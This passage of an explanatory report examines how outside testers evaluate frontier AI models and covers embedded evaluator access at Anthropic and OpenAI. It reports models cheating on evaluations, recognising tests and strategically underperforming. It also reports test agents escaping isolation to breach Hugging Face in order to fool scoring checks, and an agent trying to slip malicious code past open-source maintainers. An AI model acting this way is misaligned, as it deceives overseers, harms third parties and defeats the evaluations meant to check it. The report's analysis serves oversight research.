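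Harder replacements can be expensive. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios he had been asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, about as much as Active Site's laboratory trial. Each flaw would also stop being a fair test once somebody published it, so the tester would have a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in software that people use. One leading AI company dismissed the difficulty, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would mean testing it on other people's systems.

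### Models that cheat

AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that falls outside the task's scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports cheating in all its capability evaluations. Every model in its analysis of hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. According to The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor could miss some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks that how developers train a model matters more than how capable it is.

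Asking the models whether they had cheated did not help much. They did not admit it consistently, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI's staff therefore read the records of its published capability evaluations, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected the results. This checking takes time that testers may not have before a release. Cheating significantly affected the results of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

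Cheating can bias a threat assessment in either direction. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model solves 30 tasks as intended, fails 58 and gets the answer to the other 12 by cheating. Its success rate is 42% if the tester counts cheating as success, 30% if the tester counts it as failure, and 34% if the tester leaves those attempts out. The 42% may overstate the threat, but the 30% may understate it, because the model might have solved some of the 12 as intended if it had not found a shortcut. In hacking tests, a model that breaks into the testing system has also demonstrated a real hacking skill, even if it is not the one the tester wanted to examine.

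### Models that recognise a test

In Apollo's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra remarked in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the evaluation's three-day window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.17% of all runs, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half the runs, it misbehaves in 0.34% of the rest, which is still very low. If it suspects a test in 99% of runs, usually without writing this down, it misbehaves in 17% of the rest. A tester can count only the suspicions the model writes down, and so may be unable to tell these two cases apart.

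Test awareness can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Hiding what it can do has the same effect, and Apollo found evidence that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had strategically underperformed. A model might also refuse a red team more firmly than it would refuse a real criminal, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. But a model may also do something harmful because it believes it is in a simulation where nobody will get hurt. The tester would then overestimate how readily the model would do the same in ordinary use.

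### Tests that reached real targets

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no solution. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the breach a "warning shot" and attributes it mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

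OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

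OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two groups found about 700 agents had taken part. The agents already had answers to their tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to cheat the scoring software into accepting them. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the software did not run the check they were trying to evade.

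The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so outsiders still depend on OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May and June. Those signs are the most relevant to whether the company could have prevented the attack.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test environments, restricted internet access and put more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes regular automated security tests and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

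AISI's incident later that month began with an outdated risk assessment. AISI had given agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

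Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would behave this way, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it left behind. In some runs, a configuration error also made the task seem impossible to finish within its intended scope.

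AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. It is also adding checks that each task has a legitimate solution, searching past evaluations for similar behaviour, and arranging for METR to review the incident.

OpenAI (2026) describes a simpler accident at Irregular, whose test was supposed to have no internet connection. A configuration error connected it to the internet, the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular paused the evaluations, and OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope, internet access and stopping conditions of outside tests.

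Such precautions are clearly necessary, but an offline test may understate what criminals could do with the same model.

### Earlier, renewable and automated tests

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outsiders to test during training as well.

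This argument is strongest for harm that a model does without human direction. Most criminals cannot use a model before its release, so for misuse, earlier access mainly gives testers more time. They could prepare on an early checkpoint, but they would have to repeat the most important tests on the final version because developers keep changing both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI, for example, changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after AISI's test.

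Private tests keep the answers out of training data but make the results harder for others to check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, says inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare and reproducing a test may require a model's weights. Testers can also replace the tasks regularly, but this prevents saturation only if the new tasks are hard enough, and even Zero Energy was too easy for the newest models. A tester that kept a few old tasks in each round could at least compare new models with earlier ones.

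Automated red teams suit short deadlines better, since software can try thousands of attacks in a few days. But a cap on requests hinders software more than it hinders a human expert, who needs fewer attempts. People also have to check the software's judgements. AISI revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples people had identified.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers also need to monitor a model closely and be able to pause it or return to an earlier version. This is sensible advice except for open-weight models, which developers can't pause or roll back once the weights are released.

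### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had started work. The team has company equipment, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. METR receives no payment from Anthropic. It also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

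Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives customer data and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, but they know how much is missing.

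OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with pilots for METR, Apollo, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The terms for Apollo and Transluce are more restrictive than those Anthropic gave METR.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Anthropic can require redactions and decides what falls within the predefined categories |
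| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally |

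Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can explain publicly how these conditions limit its work. Apollo soon did so. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction because an internal model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce found a similar problem, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that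 the arrangement does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

The OpenAI pilots also focus on whether models act against their developer's intentions, so they will provide little evidence about how much a new model would help a novice make a weapon or a criminal break into a company. Anthropic's other outside evaluators include SecureBio, which is better placed to study biological misuse.

### Voluntary access and legal powers

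Testers who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to criticise that developer. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Chan thinks this dependence also leads to short testing periods and limited access.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw.

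METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. Its May 2026 review found that the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. These cases show that testers can withhold approval, but outsiders cannot know how many criticisms testers have softened or never made.

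A law could give testers a right of access, guarantee them a minimum testing period before release, and let someone other than the developer decide on redactions. It would also cover companies that do not volunteer for testing. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator and the bank cannot send them away. Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR would have no recourse except to complain.

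Legal powers have drawbacks too. They would not create more experts or harder tests, and a law that prescribed particular tests might still require those tests after models had saturated them. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues, but they might be more guarded with an inspector who could penalise the company. A government may also use its powers without explaining its evidence, as Anthropic says happened with Fable 5. Government testers can also make mistakes, as AISI's incident showed.

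The strongest argument is therefore for a narrow law that guarantees testers time and access but lets them choose the tests. A minimum of three weeks, for example, would allow 11 consecutive runs of 42.6 hours, while three days allows only one. Such a law would delay every release, including those that turned out to be harmless, and a national law might put domestic developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones.

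Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but these do not guarantee testers any time before a release. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
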